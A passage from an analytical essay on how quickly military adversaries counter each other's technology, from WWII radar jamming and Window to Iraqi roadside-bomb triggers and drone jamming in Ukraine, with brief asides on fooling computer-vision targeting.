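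The Luftwaffe also had a more precise system, *X-Gerät*, which a specialist unit had used over Britain since August. That unit led the raid on Coventry on 14 November. British stations tried to jam its beams, but they sent the wrong audio tone and the German receivers filtered it out. The British discovered the mistake from equipment in a crashed bomber and soon corrected it. Murray attributes the damage to Coventry to the clear moonlight, so the right tone might not have saved the city.

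By the time the Luftwaffe turned to a third system in early 1941, British scientists had worked out how it operated and could jam it almost as soon as it came into wide use. They were getting faster, probably because the same people were tackling similar devices each time. On 8 May 1941, German crews sent to Derby bombed Nottingham, and crews sent to Nottingham hit open country. Later that month the bombers began leaving for the invasion of the Soviet Union, so nobody knows how long a fourth system would have lasted.

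### Metal strips that both sides held back

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects the echoes. A thin metal strip returns a strong echo if it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength:

$$L \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The German *Würzburg* radar, which guided night fighters and guns, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked best against it. A falling bundle of these strips, which the British called *Window*, looked like a bomber on the screen.

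In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a German station at Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back a Würzburg radar. Jones learned from it the limits of its tuning and that it had no built-in protection against false echoes. This gave the British something close to white-box access to the German defences and good reason to expect the strips to work.

The British held back Window, metal strips that confused radar, for about eighteen months. The Germans could learn the method from a single recovered strip, and the RAF feared that German bombers would then use it against British radar. Murray notes that many in the RAF opposed all electronic jamming for this reason well into 1942, although the British and German navies were already jamming each other heavily. The Germans had discovered the same method and tested their own strips in 1942, but Göring stopped the work for fear that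 the British would hear of it.

Holding back a countermeasure makes sense if the enemy's copy would do more harm than the original would do good before the enemy adapts. By mid-1943 that balance had shifted in Britain's favour. Most German bombers were in use elsewhere, while Bomber Command, the RAF's bombing force, had grown from 593 front-line aircraft in February to 787 in August. In May a German crew had defected with their night fighter, which confirmed that its radar used the same wavelength as the ground radar. Strips cut to a single length would therefore blind both.

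Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft in 43 major attacks between March and the end of June 1943, flying without the protection of Window. Murray still thinks the delay may not have been a bad thing, because earlier use would have forced the Germans to rebuild their night defences sooner. The strips' greatest effect lasted only weeks once they were used, which gives his argument some support.

### How the night fighters recovered

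Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. German operators saw what looked like tens of thousands of bombers. Each ground radar station had been guiding one fighter towards one bomber, and that method stopped working at once. The RAF lost 1.5% of its bombers on the first raid, then 2.2%, 3.5% and 4% on the next three, the last of which was in early August. Bad weather spoiled the fourth raid and may account for some of its losses, but the loss rate had already more than doubled by the third.

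The Germans easily identified the cause, since the strips lay all over the ground and their scientists knew the principle. The Luftwaffe adopted two tactics that did not need a precise radar fix on any one bomber. In "wild sow", day fighters flew over the burning city and attacked bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. In "tame sow", controllers on the ground directed night fighters into the stream of bombers, where the pilots found their own targets.

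Both were in place by mid-August, about three weeks after the first Hamburg raid. On 17 August the RAF lost 40 of 597 bombers (6.7%) in an attack on the rocket research station at Peenemünde. The bombers flew by moonlight, which always helped the defenders and so probably added to the losses.

The Luftwaffe took three weeks to adopt these tactics, but some of its officers had wanted them before Window gave it a reason to change. Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed wild sow in the spring, when the old system was already failing because the RAF sent its bombers through in a dense stream. Göring's staff had asked for radar to support free-ranging fighters on 21 July, three days before Hamburg.

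New equipment took longer. German engineers had been developing an airborne radar called SN2, and were about to drop it because it lost targets at close range. But its wavelength was over three metres, so 27-centimetre strips hardly affected it, and the Luftwaffe rushed it into production. By early November factories had made 300 sets, but mechanics had fitted only 49 to aircraft, and only 12 of those were working at the end of the month. Reliable sets began to arrive in January 1944, almost six months after Hamburg.

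Meanwhile, the RAF countered with broadcasters in England who posed as German controllers and gave German fighters false directions. When that stopped working, the British jammed the controllers' frequencies. In January 1944 Bomber Command stopped dropping flares to mark its routes, because they guided German pilots as well as British ones. That reduced losses, but more crews lost their way and the bombing became less accurate. The RAF still lost 73 aircraft, or 9.1%, in a raid on Berlin on 24 March.

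British scientists got their best look at the SN2 radar in July 1944, when a German pilot mistakenly landed a night fighter carrying it at an airfield in Suffolk. The aircraft also had a receiver that homed on *Monica*, a device meant to warn British crews of fighters behind them. Within weeks the RAF was dropping longer strips against SN2 and had removed Monica from its bombers. SN2 had kept most of its advantage for about half a year, but lost much of it soon after the British could examine one.

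### The U-boats' warning receivers

German submarines, or U-boats, spent most of their time on the surface because their diesel engines needed air and their batteries had to be recharged. They crossed the Bay of Biscay at night to avoid aircraft. In June 1942 British aircraft began attacking them there in the dark, using radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres to find a boat and a powerful searchlight, the Leigh light, to illuminate it during the final approach.

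Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, soon ordered them to stay submerged as much as possible in the bay. From August they carried *Metox*, a receiver that picked up the radar's pulses and gave the crew time to dive. By autumn, Metox had taken away much of the aircraft's surprise. The Germans took two to three months to respond, which is quick for a countermeasure that needs equipment, partly because they had diagnosed the problem correctly and the receiver was simple to make.

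In March 1943 Allied aircraft started using a radar with a wavelength of ten centimetres, which the U-boats' Metox receivers couldn't detect. U-boats again came under attack at night without warning. When Metox gave no signal, it could mean that the aircraft had no radar, or that they had one Metox couldn't detect. German experts tended to rule out the second explanation. As late as November 1942 Wilhelm Runge, a leading radar scientist at Telefunken, had said that such short wavelengths could achieve little, and only at great cost.

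The Germans had evidence against this view before the U-boats needed it. In February 1943 they recovered a British bomber's *H2S*, a radar that showed the crew the ground below, and were astonished to find that it used a wavelength of about ten centimetres. But the navy still suspected other causes, especially the Metox sets. These gave off weak radio signals, and that summer a captured British airman told his interrogators that aircraft were homing on those signals. Around the beginning of August, Dönitz ordered his boats to stop using Metox.

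The first receivers for ten-centimetre radar, called Naxos, reached U-boats around October, seven months after the radar entered service. They were fragile and gave only short warning. By then the Allies were moving to three-centimetre radar, and the Germans had no receiver for it in service until mid-1944.

Dönitz changed tactics sooner, in May 1943, when he ordered boats to cross the bay on the surface by day and fight aircraft with their guns. Aircrews learned to circle out of range and call for help, U-boat losses were heavy, and he gave up the policy in August. Murray attributes the U-boats' defeat that year to better weapons, trained escort groups, direction-finding equipment and codebreaking as well as radar. Because a U-boat could be found in so many ways, its commander had little chance of telling which one had revealed his position.

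### The SA-2 over North Vietnam

The Soviet SA-2 was a large anti-aircraft missile tracked by ground radar and steered by radio. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first site in North Vietnam in April 1965. The US Air Force already had some protection. Its first electronic-warfare B-66s, unarmed aircraft that located and jammed enemy radars, arrived in South-East Asia that spring, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Blinding the Enemy*.

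On 24 July 1965 an SA-2 shot down an American fighter for the first time. Three days later the Air Force sent low-flying bombers against two suspected missile sites and lost six aircraft. One site held dummy missiles and the other was empty. The Air Force had responded quickly, but the missiles had already moved, and its bombers flew into fire from ordinary anti-aircraft guns.

The more lasting answer was the *Wild Weasel*, a fighter with receivers that led its crew to missile radars to attack. Wild Weasels destroyed their first site on 22 December 1965, five months after the first loss. From the spring of 1966 they also carried missiles that homed on radar signals. North Vietnamese crews responded by transmitting only briefly or switching off their radars when they saw an attack coming. This protected the radars, but a surface-to-air missile usually missed if its radar went silent, so the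 Wild Weasels could succeed without hitting anything. Wildenberg's *Spy Planes, Intruders, and Wild Weasels* describes Vietnam as the first war in which such aircraft became a major part of planning.

Jamming pods, which let each fighter protect itself, took longer to adopt. A trial in 1965 failed, and Air Force fighters carried them regularly only from autumn 1966. *Fleet Air Defense*, Hyatt's history in the journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a countermeasure the laboratory devised after heavy early losses. Jamming slowed the missile system's responses, and the pilot then made a set manoeuvre that the missile couldn't follow, so neither step had to defeat the missile alone.

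Hyatt writes that this cut the system's effectiveness to near zero. He gives no dates or loss figures, and the claim can't hold for the whole war, because SA-2s shot down 15 B-52 heavy bombers over North Vietnam in eleven days in December 1972. The B-52s had jammers, but on the first nights they came in along similar routes and made the same turn after bombing. Six were lost on the third night. By 26 December planners had the bombers arriving from several directions at almost the same time, and two were lost that night. The change took less than a week and used the same aircraft and much the same equipment.

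### The SA-6 in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and their armies advanced under the cover of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. One of these, the SA-6, was carried on tracked vehicles and homed in on radar energy reflected from its target. Israeli aircraft had warning receivers and jammers for older missiles, but these gave little protection against the SA-6, which used a different type of radar signal.

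On 7 October 1973 Israeli jets attacked Syria's missile batteries, but their photographs of the sites were out of date and many launchers had moved. Israel lost six Phantoms and destroyed one battery. It lost about 100 aircraft in the whole war, many in the first days, although guns and other missiles caused a good share of the losses.

Israel's effective countermeasure was a ground attack. Its troops crossed the Suez Canal on the night of 15 October and began overrunning missile sites on the far side, which opened gaps for its aircraft. American jamming equipment arrived during the fighting, but Israel still had no dependable electronic countermeasure to the SA-6 when the war ended after 19 days. The response time for an electronic countermeasure is therefore censored, meaning that it is known only to be longer than 19 days.

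Before the war, Israel had studied parts of the newest Soviet air-defence radar, which its commandos carried off from Egypt in December 1969. But that was a different radar, and studying it didn't show them how to jam a missile they had never examined. Murray writes that Israel's forces also made no rigorous study of their victory in 1967, when they had destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground. Their plans for the next war assumed that they would have several days' warning and would attack first.

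### Tactics in weeks, equipment in months

The intervals in the table start at the first use of each device, or, for Knickebein, at its discovery. Most are accurate only to within a few weeks.

| Device and date | Side replying | First change of tactics | First useful new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein beams, June 1940 | Britain | None recorded | Under 3 months |
| X-Gerät beams, August 1940 | Britain | None recorded | About 3 months |
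| Jamming of Knickebein, September 1940 | Germany | About 2 months | Already had X-Gerät |
| 1.5-metre radar with searchlight, June 1942 | Germany | Weeks | 2 to 3 months |
| Ten-centimetre radar, March 1943 | Germany | About 2 months (failed) | About 7 months |
| Window, July 1943 | Germany | About 3 weeks | 4 to 6 months |
| SN2 radar, winter of 1943–44 | Britain | None recorded | About 6 months |
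| SA-2 missile, July 1965 | United States | 3 days (failed) | 5 months for Wild Weasels, about 15 for pods |
| SA-6 missile, October 1973 | Israel | 1 day (failed), about 10 days for the ground attack | None within 19 days |

In every case where both the tactical response and the equipment response are dated, tactics changed first. Tactical changes took between a day and two months, while new equipment took between two months and more than a year. These cases fit fairly well with the usual rule that tactics change in days or weeks and equipment in months.

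But several of the quickest changes failed. The attackers lost six aircraft in each of the raids of July 1965 and October 1973 and achieved little, and Dönitz's order to fight on the surface made things worse. A commander can issue a new order overnight without understanding the problem. The changes that worked took from several days to a few weeks, and the people who made them usually already had an idea to try or had seen the enemy's method several times.

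Equipment could also arrive quickly if somebody had already built most of it. Hospital machines became jammers within days or weeks. In the summer of 1943, German squadrons began fitting fighters with upward-firing cannons to attack bombers from the blind spot underneath. The SN2 radar took under six months because engineers had nearly finished it for another purpose. If they had started from nothing in July 1943, it would probably have missed the winter's fighting.

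Hyatt describes the usual delay between seeing a threat and fielding an answer as "shooting behind the rabbit". By the time the new equipment arrives, the enemy has moved on. The problem continued after Vietnam. *How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (Canan, 1989) quotes a complaint in a 1981 Pentagon memo that the services designed equipment only against weapons the enemy had already deployed or nearly finished. The services then tried to design for predicted Soviet weapons instead. They expected Soviet radars to switch to digital processing, as American ones had, but the Soviets mostly kept their older electronics, so the new American jammers worked badly against them.

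Equipment that takes a long time to develop can be worth waiting for if it removes the weakness itself. Early American anti-aircraft missiles found their target's direction by rotating an antenna beam around it and timing how the signal rose and fell. An enemy jammer could vary the strength of its own signal at a similar rate and send the missile the wrong way. Engineers added a separate fix for each pattern of jamming, and Hyatt writes that these fixes often caused more problems than they solved.

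In the early 1960s the laboratory turned to *monopulse*, which compares the signals from several beams at the same instant. A flickering jammer affects all the beams together, so the comparison still gives the right direction. In test firings, the first missile with this design did better against jamming targets than against silent ones, because the jammer served as a beacon. Monopulse dealt with a whole class of attacks, as did the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early.

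### What slowed learning and what sped it up

Murray mainly argues that armed forces go to war with expectations about how it will go, and that the ones that adapt quickly are those willing to check these expectations against evidence. A wrong diagnosis is the most damaging kind of failure because everything that follows from it is wasted. The U-boat crews who switched off Metox, for example, were responding sensibly to a problem they didn't have.

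The RAF made a similar mistake over the upward-firing guns. A few crews reported that fighters were shooting at them from below, but their debriefing officers refused to believe them. Other crews saw bombers explode and decided the Germans were firing special shells to frighten them. RAF intelligence remained unaware of the tactic through the winter of 1943–44.

Contact between combat units and scientists also made a difference. Hugh Dowding, who ran RAF research before he led its fighters in 1940, flew in test aircraft and insisted on posting officers alongside the scientists. In Murray's account, German commanders treated scientists as technicians who took orders. The British also had lapses. Jones warned that bombers were giving themselves away by leaving on the transmitters that identified them to friendly radar. Bomber Command did little, partly because crews had heard a rumour that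 the signals jammed German radar, until an intercepted German message proved him right.

Captured equipment sped up diagnosis more than anything else in these cases. The British used it to work out how to blind the Würzburg, correct their jamming of X-Gerät and identify SN2. The Germans took a Monica set from a crashed bomber and built a receiver that homed on its signals. A captured device helps only if the right people act on it, however. The Germans had a captured ten-centimetre radar in February 1943, but U-boats did not get a receiver for that wavelength until October.

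Militaries sometimes learned slowly because they had little evidence. Between November 1943 and February 1944, bad weather meant that RAF aircraft could photograph the damage to Berlin only twice. U-boat crews that met the new radar often didn't survive to describe it, so the reports that reached Dönitz came disproportionately from boats that had escaped. Commanders often knew only how many aircraft or boats were missing, so they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause.

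Skills also fade between wars. *The Radar Eye Blinded* (Kuehl, 1992) describes how the US Air Force sent most of its electronic-warfare specialists home after 1945 and scrapped or sold most of the equipment. Its bomber command rebuilt the skills, but its tactical command showed little interest, and Kuehl writes that many pilots came to regret this in Vietnam. Dickson, in *Electronic Warfare in Vietnam*, concludes that American aircraft there were inadequately protected and that crews and commanders were inadequately trained. The Air Force therefore spent part of the delay after July 1965 relearning things it had known twenty years earlier.

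Murray is more convincing on these particular causes than on national or institutional character. He judges the German leadership harshly for failing to learn, yet the Luftwaffe recovered from Window within weeks. The RAF, which he generally rates higher on technology, took until 1941 to accept that most of its crews couldn't find a city at night. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to call the winner adaptable. The shock of Hamburg may explain the German recovery better than any lasting trait.

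### Gaps in the record

Historians write about the beams, Window and the Wild Weasels because the responses were clever and the stakes were high. Countermeasures that failed in testing and devices that no enemy countered are much less well documented, so the intervals in the table are probably shorter than they would be for a random sample of wartime devices. Any estimate of a rate of learning from such cases needs to correct for that bias.

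Secrecy makes the middle dates the least certain, since the date when the enemy understood a weapon may be recorded only in an intelligence file, or not at all. The foreword to *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, Nalty's history for the US Air Force, describes a difficult security problem because key material was so closely held. An air force that has broken an enemy's system also has good reason to hide that it has done so. Window shows how far apart the dates can be. The British understood the weakness in German radar by early 1942, but a German officer judging only by events would have dated their discovery to 24 July 1943.

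## Roadside bombs in Iraq and drones in Ukraine

The insurgents who fought American and British troops in Iraq after the March 2003 invasion could change a weapon with parts from a shop, whereas the engineers who fought over radio beams and radar had needed laboratories and factories. By 2007, the insurgents' home-made bombs had caused nearly two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths, according to *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007), a Washington Post account based on more than 140 interviews.

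### Jammers and triggers in Iraq

Many of the early bombs had radio triggers, which let the bomber keep a safe distance and choose the moment. A jammer on a vehicle drowns out the trigger signal with noise, so the bomb doesn't explode as the vehicle passes.

American forces had encountered a few such bombs in Afghanistan in 2002, according to an extract from Atkinson's series in Small Wars Journal. By the end of that year, the US Navy had a jammer called Acorn, which blocked a set of radio frequencies. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* reports that bombers soon learned to use other frequencies and later to counter the Army's next jammer, but it gives no exact dates for either adaptation.

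The best dates come from the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, which mainly covers the British-run area in the south-east. In September 2003 British defence intelligence estimated that about half of all bomb incidents involved radio triggers. In November the Ministry of Defence requested £73 million for a new jammer, because the most serious threats were new and some existing equipment couldn't deal with them.

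On 1 October 2004 the same intelligence staff reported that bombers were using *command wires* more often. These carry the signal to the bomb along a cable, where jammers cannot block it. The staff judged this a deliberate attempt to get round jamming. They also predicted that better jammers would lead bombers to use such triggers even more, and that devices combining radio with infrared sensors would reach Iraq within a year.

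The first infrared-triggered attack in the British area killed a soldier on 29 May 2005, eight months after the prediction. Three weeks later, a paper for the service chiefs described Britain's existing countermeasures there as largely ineffective. The first two sets of new equipment arrived on 2 October, 18 weeks after the attack. The Army still described them as two sets on trial in mid-November, so 18 weeks is only the time to first use, and most patrols waited longer for protection.

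The bombers' method had spread faster than that. By 3 August, nine weeks after the first attack, insurgents had used infrared triggers across the British area and further north. In late November a visiting general reported that each such attack was killing more than one coalition soldier on average.

British commanders changed their tactics sooner. By 6 June they had stopped using unprotected vehicles on roads in the province where the attack took place. On 16 July a bomb killed three soldiers in one of the lightly armoured Land Rovers that replaced them, and by 27 July patrols there were using Warriors, which are much heavier tracked vehicles. These changes took some troops away from their main job, training Iraqi police and soldiers, to escort convoys.

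All of the new triggers were really older methods. The insurgents seem to have kept several in reserve and used the less convenient ones more as jammers spread. *New Iraqi Threat* (2005) quotes an American colonel calling the pressure-triggered bomb "the new weapon out there", but an intelligence officer in the same brigade said insurgents had used it on and off since autumn 2003. The command wire is older still, but less convenient because the bomber has to hide it and stay near the other end.

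In October 2005, British defence intelligence reported that Iraqi insurgents had taken less than three years to far exceed the bomb-making expertise that the IRA had built up over some 30 years in Northern Ireland. It attributed most of this to foreign fighters, especially to methods associated with the Lebanese group Hizballah. The insurgents therefore gained much of their speed by copying methods that others had already developed.

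Bombers in different parts of Iraq changed triggers at different times. A summary of bomb types in the Iraq Inquiry says radio triggers were the most common until mid-2005, and that command wires became more common from 2006. But *If you don't go after the network* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that in early 2006 radio-triggered bombs still made up 70% of bombs in some areas and caused more than half of all American combat deaths. Both accounts can be right if bombers kept using radio wherever it still worked.

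American jammers eventually made radio triggers much less useful. In *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, Shachtman (2011) writes that after several upgrades the jammers stopped insurgents from using remote-controlled bombs. By then the Pentagon had bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. Shachtman wrote this after one of the contractors offered him access. The cycle therefore ended, but it took years, and the bombers had other triggers to fall back on.

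### Casualties per bomb

JIEDDO, the Pentagon's agency for countering these bombs, measured progress by how many bombs it took to cause one coalition casualty. Its *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) states that in June 2003 each bomb caused more than one casualty on average, but by the end of 2008 it took more than nine bombs to cause one.

The ratio leaves out how many bombs there were:

$$\text{casualties} = \text{bombs} \times \text{casualties per bomb}$$

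If each bomb does a ninth of the harm but insurgents plant nine times as many, the same number of soldiers are hurt. Something like this happened in the middle of the war. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports one attack every 48 minutes in 2005, or 30 a day, twice the rate of the year before. Casualties were still rising, but more slowly than the number of bombs, and the head of the counter-bomb task force took the slower rise as a sign that its work was effective.

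By September 2008, bomb incidents in Iraq had fallen to 33% of their level a year earlier, and coalition casualties from bombs to 16%. Casualties per incident had roughly halved, a smaller drop than the two-thirds fall in incidents, so fewer bombs accounted for most of the improvement. JIEDDO gives several reasons for the fall in incidents besides its own work, including American troop reinforcements, a ceasefire by a leading Shia militia and many Sunni groups turning against al-Qaeda.

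Figures from 2007 also suggest that countermeasures did not cause the decline in bomb incidents. Miles, writing for the American Forces Press Service, gives 3,239 incidents for March, of which 1,641 were explosions, and 1,560 for October, of which 763 were explosions. The number of incidents halved, but the share of bombs that exploded barely changed, from 51% to 49%. If countermeasures had been the cause, troops should have found or blocked a noticeably larger share of the bombs.

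An average can also hide a new method that works very well. On 3 August 2005, a bomb buried under a road near Haditha destroyed an armoured carrier and killed 14 Marines. Over the following year, such attacks in western Iraq rose from a few a month to about four a day. By early summer 2007, buried bombs were killing more American troops than all other roadside bombs combined. The insurgents had stopped trying to defeat the armour on the sides of vehicles and attacked from underneath instead.

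The measure excludes Iraqis. Atkinson cites an estimate of 11,000 Iraqi civilian casualties from bombs in the first half of 2007, and CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* cautions that the trend for Iraqis may have been very different from the trend for Americans. This matters for judging jammers because a jammer that protects a convoy leaves the bomb in the road, where it can still harm the next people to pass.

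*The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), a study by the House Armed Services Committee's oversight panel, criticised the ratio of casualties per bomb on several of these grounds. It added that the ratio also depends on surveillance, better armour and tips from local people, so it can't show which programme worked. JIEDDO had begun to record shifts in the type and location of bombs and compare them with the dates when new equipment arrived, which was the one change the study found promising. Unlike the ratio, such a record could show how long each countermeasure remained effective.

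### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States gave Ukraine shells, rockets and bombs that steer by GPS. Military engineers had known for decades that a transmitter near the target can drown out a GPS signal, because the signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground.

The most widely quoted figures are for the 155-millimetre Excalibur shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) reproduces his statement. At those rates, the average number of shells needed per hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17. If the hit rate fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every 12 days.

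Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower fall in the hit rate. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, they record a sharp drop "over a period of months" to below 10%, after which Ukraine's military stopped using the shells in 2023. The two accounts agree on how badly the shell did in the end, so the final hit rate is better supported than the six-week timeline. The Ukrainian assessments are also closer to the source because they come from the side that fired the shells.

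Even if six weeks is right, it may mostly be the time the Russians needed to notice the shells and move jammers to the right places, since they already had jammers and understood the weakness. In that case, it is a poor guide to how long it takes to defeat an unfamiliar weapon.

Jamming affected other weapons too. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, discusses leaked American documents that suggest jamming was causing some satellite-guided bombs to miss. These bombs carry motion sensors as a backup, but small sensor errors build up as the bomb falls. In spring 2024 the US Air Force ordered an add-on that would let a longer-range version home in on the jammer, much as monopulse missiles could in the 1960s.

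A small glide bomb launched from the ground by rocket reached Ukraine in early 2024 and also did badly under jamming. An upgraded version was ready around March 2025. The fix took about a year, far longer than Excalibur took to lose its accuracy by either estimate. Ukraine responded to Excalibur's loss of accuracy by giving up the shell.

### Radio links, software and cables

Small drones can change much faster. The pilot of a typical attack drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera, and jamming the radio link usually makes the drone crash or miss. If the drone's radio can already use another frequency, the operator may only need to change a setting. Switching to a frequency outside the radio's range requires new parts, and the enemy may then need a new jammer too.

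GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes control systems that Ukrainian developers built from civilian drone software. The systems show the operator when jamming starts, allow manual frequency changes and can switch channels automatically. The article reports that they were remarkably resistant to Russian jamming, but that their pattern of frequency changes is predictable and an enemy could in theory imitate the signal. The Russians seemed much better at jamming than at imitating the signal, so the weakness may still exist without anyone yet making much use of it. This is a field report by people working with the equipment, and it doesn't count flights or losses.

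Estimates of the pace of drone and counter-drone development in Ukraine range from days to months. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones, concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to an article from CEPA, a policy institute. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle typically lasts a few months and sometimes only a few weeks. Patt told Congress that a new weapon system is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has compressed development from years to weeks or even days.

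Bendett and Kirichenko are informed observers summarising what they have seen, and none of these statements is a measurement like the count of games in OpenAI's Arena. The statements also refer to different intervals. Patt's two weeks run from when a weapon enters service to when its performance starts to drop, while Phachulia is describing how long developers take to make something. A team could produce a new version every week for three months before one got through the jamming, and someone could fairly call that a cycle of a week or of three months.

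In a research report for LSE IDEAS, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) discuss the speed and scale of Ukraine's drone innovation separately, and cycle times need the same distinction. One workshop may find a way to counter a new jammer within days, but getting it onto thousands of drones along a front of about a thousand kilometres takes longer. The British found a similar delay with their two sets of equipment in Iraq.

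The most durable way to counter jamming was to replace the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries video and steering commands. Russian units began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian makers followed. Iraqi bombers had likewise responded to jamming by going back to command wires. The cable also has drawbacks, since the spool adds weight and the thread can snag or break.

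A fibre-optic link is a new device, so fitting one takes more than a software change. It also removes the drone's vulnerability to jamming instead of moving it to another frequency. Defenders have had to rely on physical methods such as nets and gunfire, and about two years later they still have no electronic countermeasure to the link. Measuring the drone cycle by frequency changes alone would give a figure of a few weeks and leave out this much longer gap.

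### Drones that recognise their targets

Jamming is usually strongest near the target, where the defenders keep their jammers. A drone also tends to lose its signal as it descends, because hills and buildings come between it and the pilot. Makers on both sides have therefore added software that steers the drone over the last stretch without a signal.

The simpler kind is *target lock*. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software compares each new camera frame with the last to keep that object in the centre. *Target recognition* uses a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise tanks or aircraft, so it can find them by itself. Reports and advertisements often call both AI, although target lock can follow a patch of pixels without identifying the object.

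In this war, target recognition most closely resembles the systems in the earlier cases. One side deploys a model trained on examples, and an opponent with a strong motive to defeat it studies its behavior. The opponent may also get more than black-box access by recovering crashed drones, which could contain the model itself unless their makers have encrypted or erased the memory.

A countermeasure counts as an exploit only if it works on the model but wouldn't work on a competent human looking at the same picture. Most ways of stopping an AI-guided drone don't meet this test. Nets and guns also stop drones with human pilots, thick smoke blocks any camera's view, and a good inflatable tank may fool a person as well as a program.

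One Russian measure probably meets that test. In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers parked at their bases. A person would still recognise the bombers. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example of how to confuse computer vision, saying that many models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

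Her remark shows that the idea is sound, but nobody has published how often a weapon missed because of the tyres. It is also unclear which weapon the Russians had in mind, since some missiles compare the view below them with a stored image and don't use a trained network. The obvious fix would be to add pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training data. KataGo's history suggests this would work against tyres but perhaps not against the next covering.

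Makers often say that drones with automatic guidance hit several times as often as drones that a pilot has to steer through jamming, which is plausible given how many drones lose their link. But the makers choose which flights to count and have a product to sell, and a higher hit rate under jamming doesn't show how well the model works when someone is trying to deceive it. General accounts from industry call for the same caution. Brull (2026), who heads the materials company FibreCoat, writes that every drone innovation on one side has prompted one on the other. This fits the other evidence, but Brull gives no dates or failure rates.

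It is even harder to establish how often developers retrain these models. In principle they can do it quickly. Units send back video, people label the objects in it, and a developer trains a new version and loads it onto the next batch of drones. No maker appears to have published a log of versions, release dates and hit rates, and publishing one would help the enemy. Observers report a cycle of weeks or months for drones in general, but that mostly reflects changes to radios and jammers, so it can't be used to infer the retraining rate.

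Ifri (2026), the French institute of international relations, traced eight groups of technologies through four years of the war, using open sources, industry data and interviews with soldiers and makers in Ukraine, a broader basis than most accounts have. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, argues that the important change is the combination of AI, sensors, electronic warfare and human command into networks, and that "drone warfare" is too simple a name for it. If so, it will often be hard to tell whether the recognition model caused a failed attack, because the pilot may have picked the wrong target or the drone may have gone off course before the model had anything to recognise.

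### Why these cycles can run quickly

Commercial parts give attackers a head start because other people have already paid to develop them. JIEDDO's director wrote in 2008 that his opponents could draw on the $3 trillion that companies worldwide invest in commercial technology each year. Insurgents in Iraq didn't have to develop a wireless link, and Ukrainian drone builders didn't have to write flight software from scratch. Defenders can buy the same parts, but they usually have to protect every vehicle. By late 2008 JIEDDO had spent over $2.3 billion on jamming, much of it to defeat cheap triggers.

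Software can shorten the step from an idea to a working change, because a new setting needs no factory and can go to every connected unit. Contact between soldiers and engineers helps them reach the idea sooner. After visiting Iraq in October 2005, the head of the British Army credited the rapid work on infrared triggers to the scientific adviser and his team at the divisional headquarters. In Ukraine, developers can often speak directly to the people flying their drones.

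Drone video gives both sides in Ukraine better feedback than most earlier forces had. A drone sends pictures until it crashes or loses its link, so its pilot can often tell whether jamming, a net or a mistake caused the failure.

In Iraq, the bombers got better feedback than the soldiers they attacked. A bomber who pressed a trigger and saw the vehicle drive on knew at once that something had blocked the signal. The House study points out that the soldiers inside might never learn that their jammer had saved them. So they had little way of telling which jammers worked until one failed. Insurgents also filmed successful attacks and shared the clips as propaganda, and they could share tactics over the internet.

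These advantages all arrived together in Ukraine, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributes. Urgency must matter too, because an army losing ground will accept a half-tested drone that a peacetime ministry would reject.

### Whether only the easy changes count

People who say that warfare now changes every few weeks are usually thinking of small drones, which are among the easiest weapons to modify. Looking only at the fastest-changing devices will show fast change even if others change slowly. British records from Iraq allow a partial check because they cover very different kinds of changes made by one army over the same few years.

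| British change | Starting point | First use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unprotected vehicles on the roads of one province | Infrared attack, 29 May 2005 | By 6 June 2005 | About a week |
| Countermeasure to infrared triggers | The same attack | 2 October 2005 | 18 weeks |
| Extra armour for Warriors | Scientists' advice, 28 April 2005 | September 2005 | 4 to 5 months |
| New family of armoured vehicles | Assessment began, May 2004 | 2015 to 2018 (forecast in 2006) | 11 to 14 years |

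The slowest of these was never meant only to counter roadside bombs, and arguments about weight, air transport and money delayed it. Even so, the table supports the objection, because the army could be said to adapt in a week or in a decade, depending on which row one picks.

It also casts doubt on the claim that electronic countermeasures are now fielded much faster. The British needed 18 weeks to get two sets of equipment to Iraq in 2005, whereas German U-boats had receivers for 1.5-metre radar within two to three months in 1942. The problems differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that engineers have slowed down. The gain in speed seems to be in changes that need no new equipment, such as changes to a drone's frequency or the software that controls it.

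The record in Ukraine is similarly uneven. Drone settings can change between flights, while the ground-launched glide bomb took about a year to fix and the fibre-optic link has needed no changes to resist jamming. Studies of Ukraine published so far mostly start from innovations that people noticed, as histories of earlier wars do.

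## Estimating how fast adversaries learn

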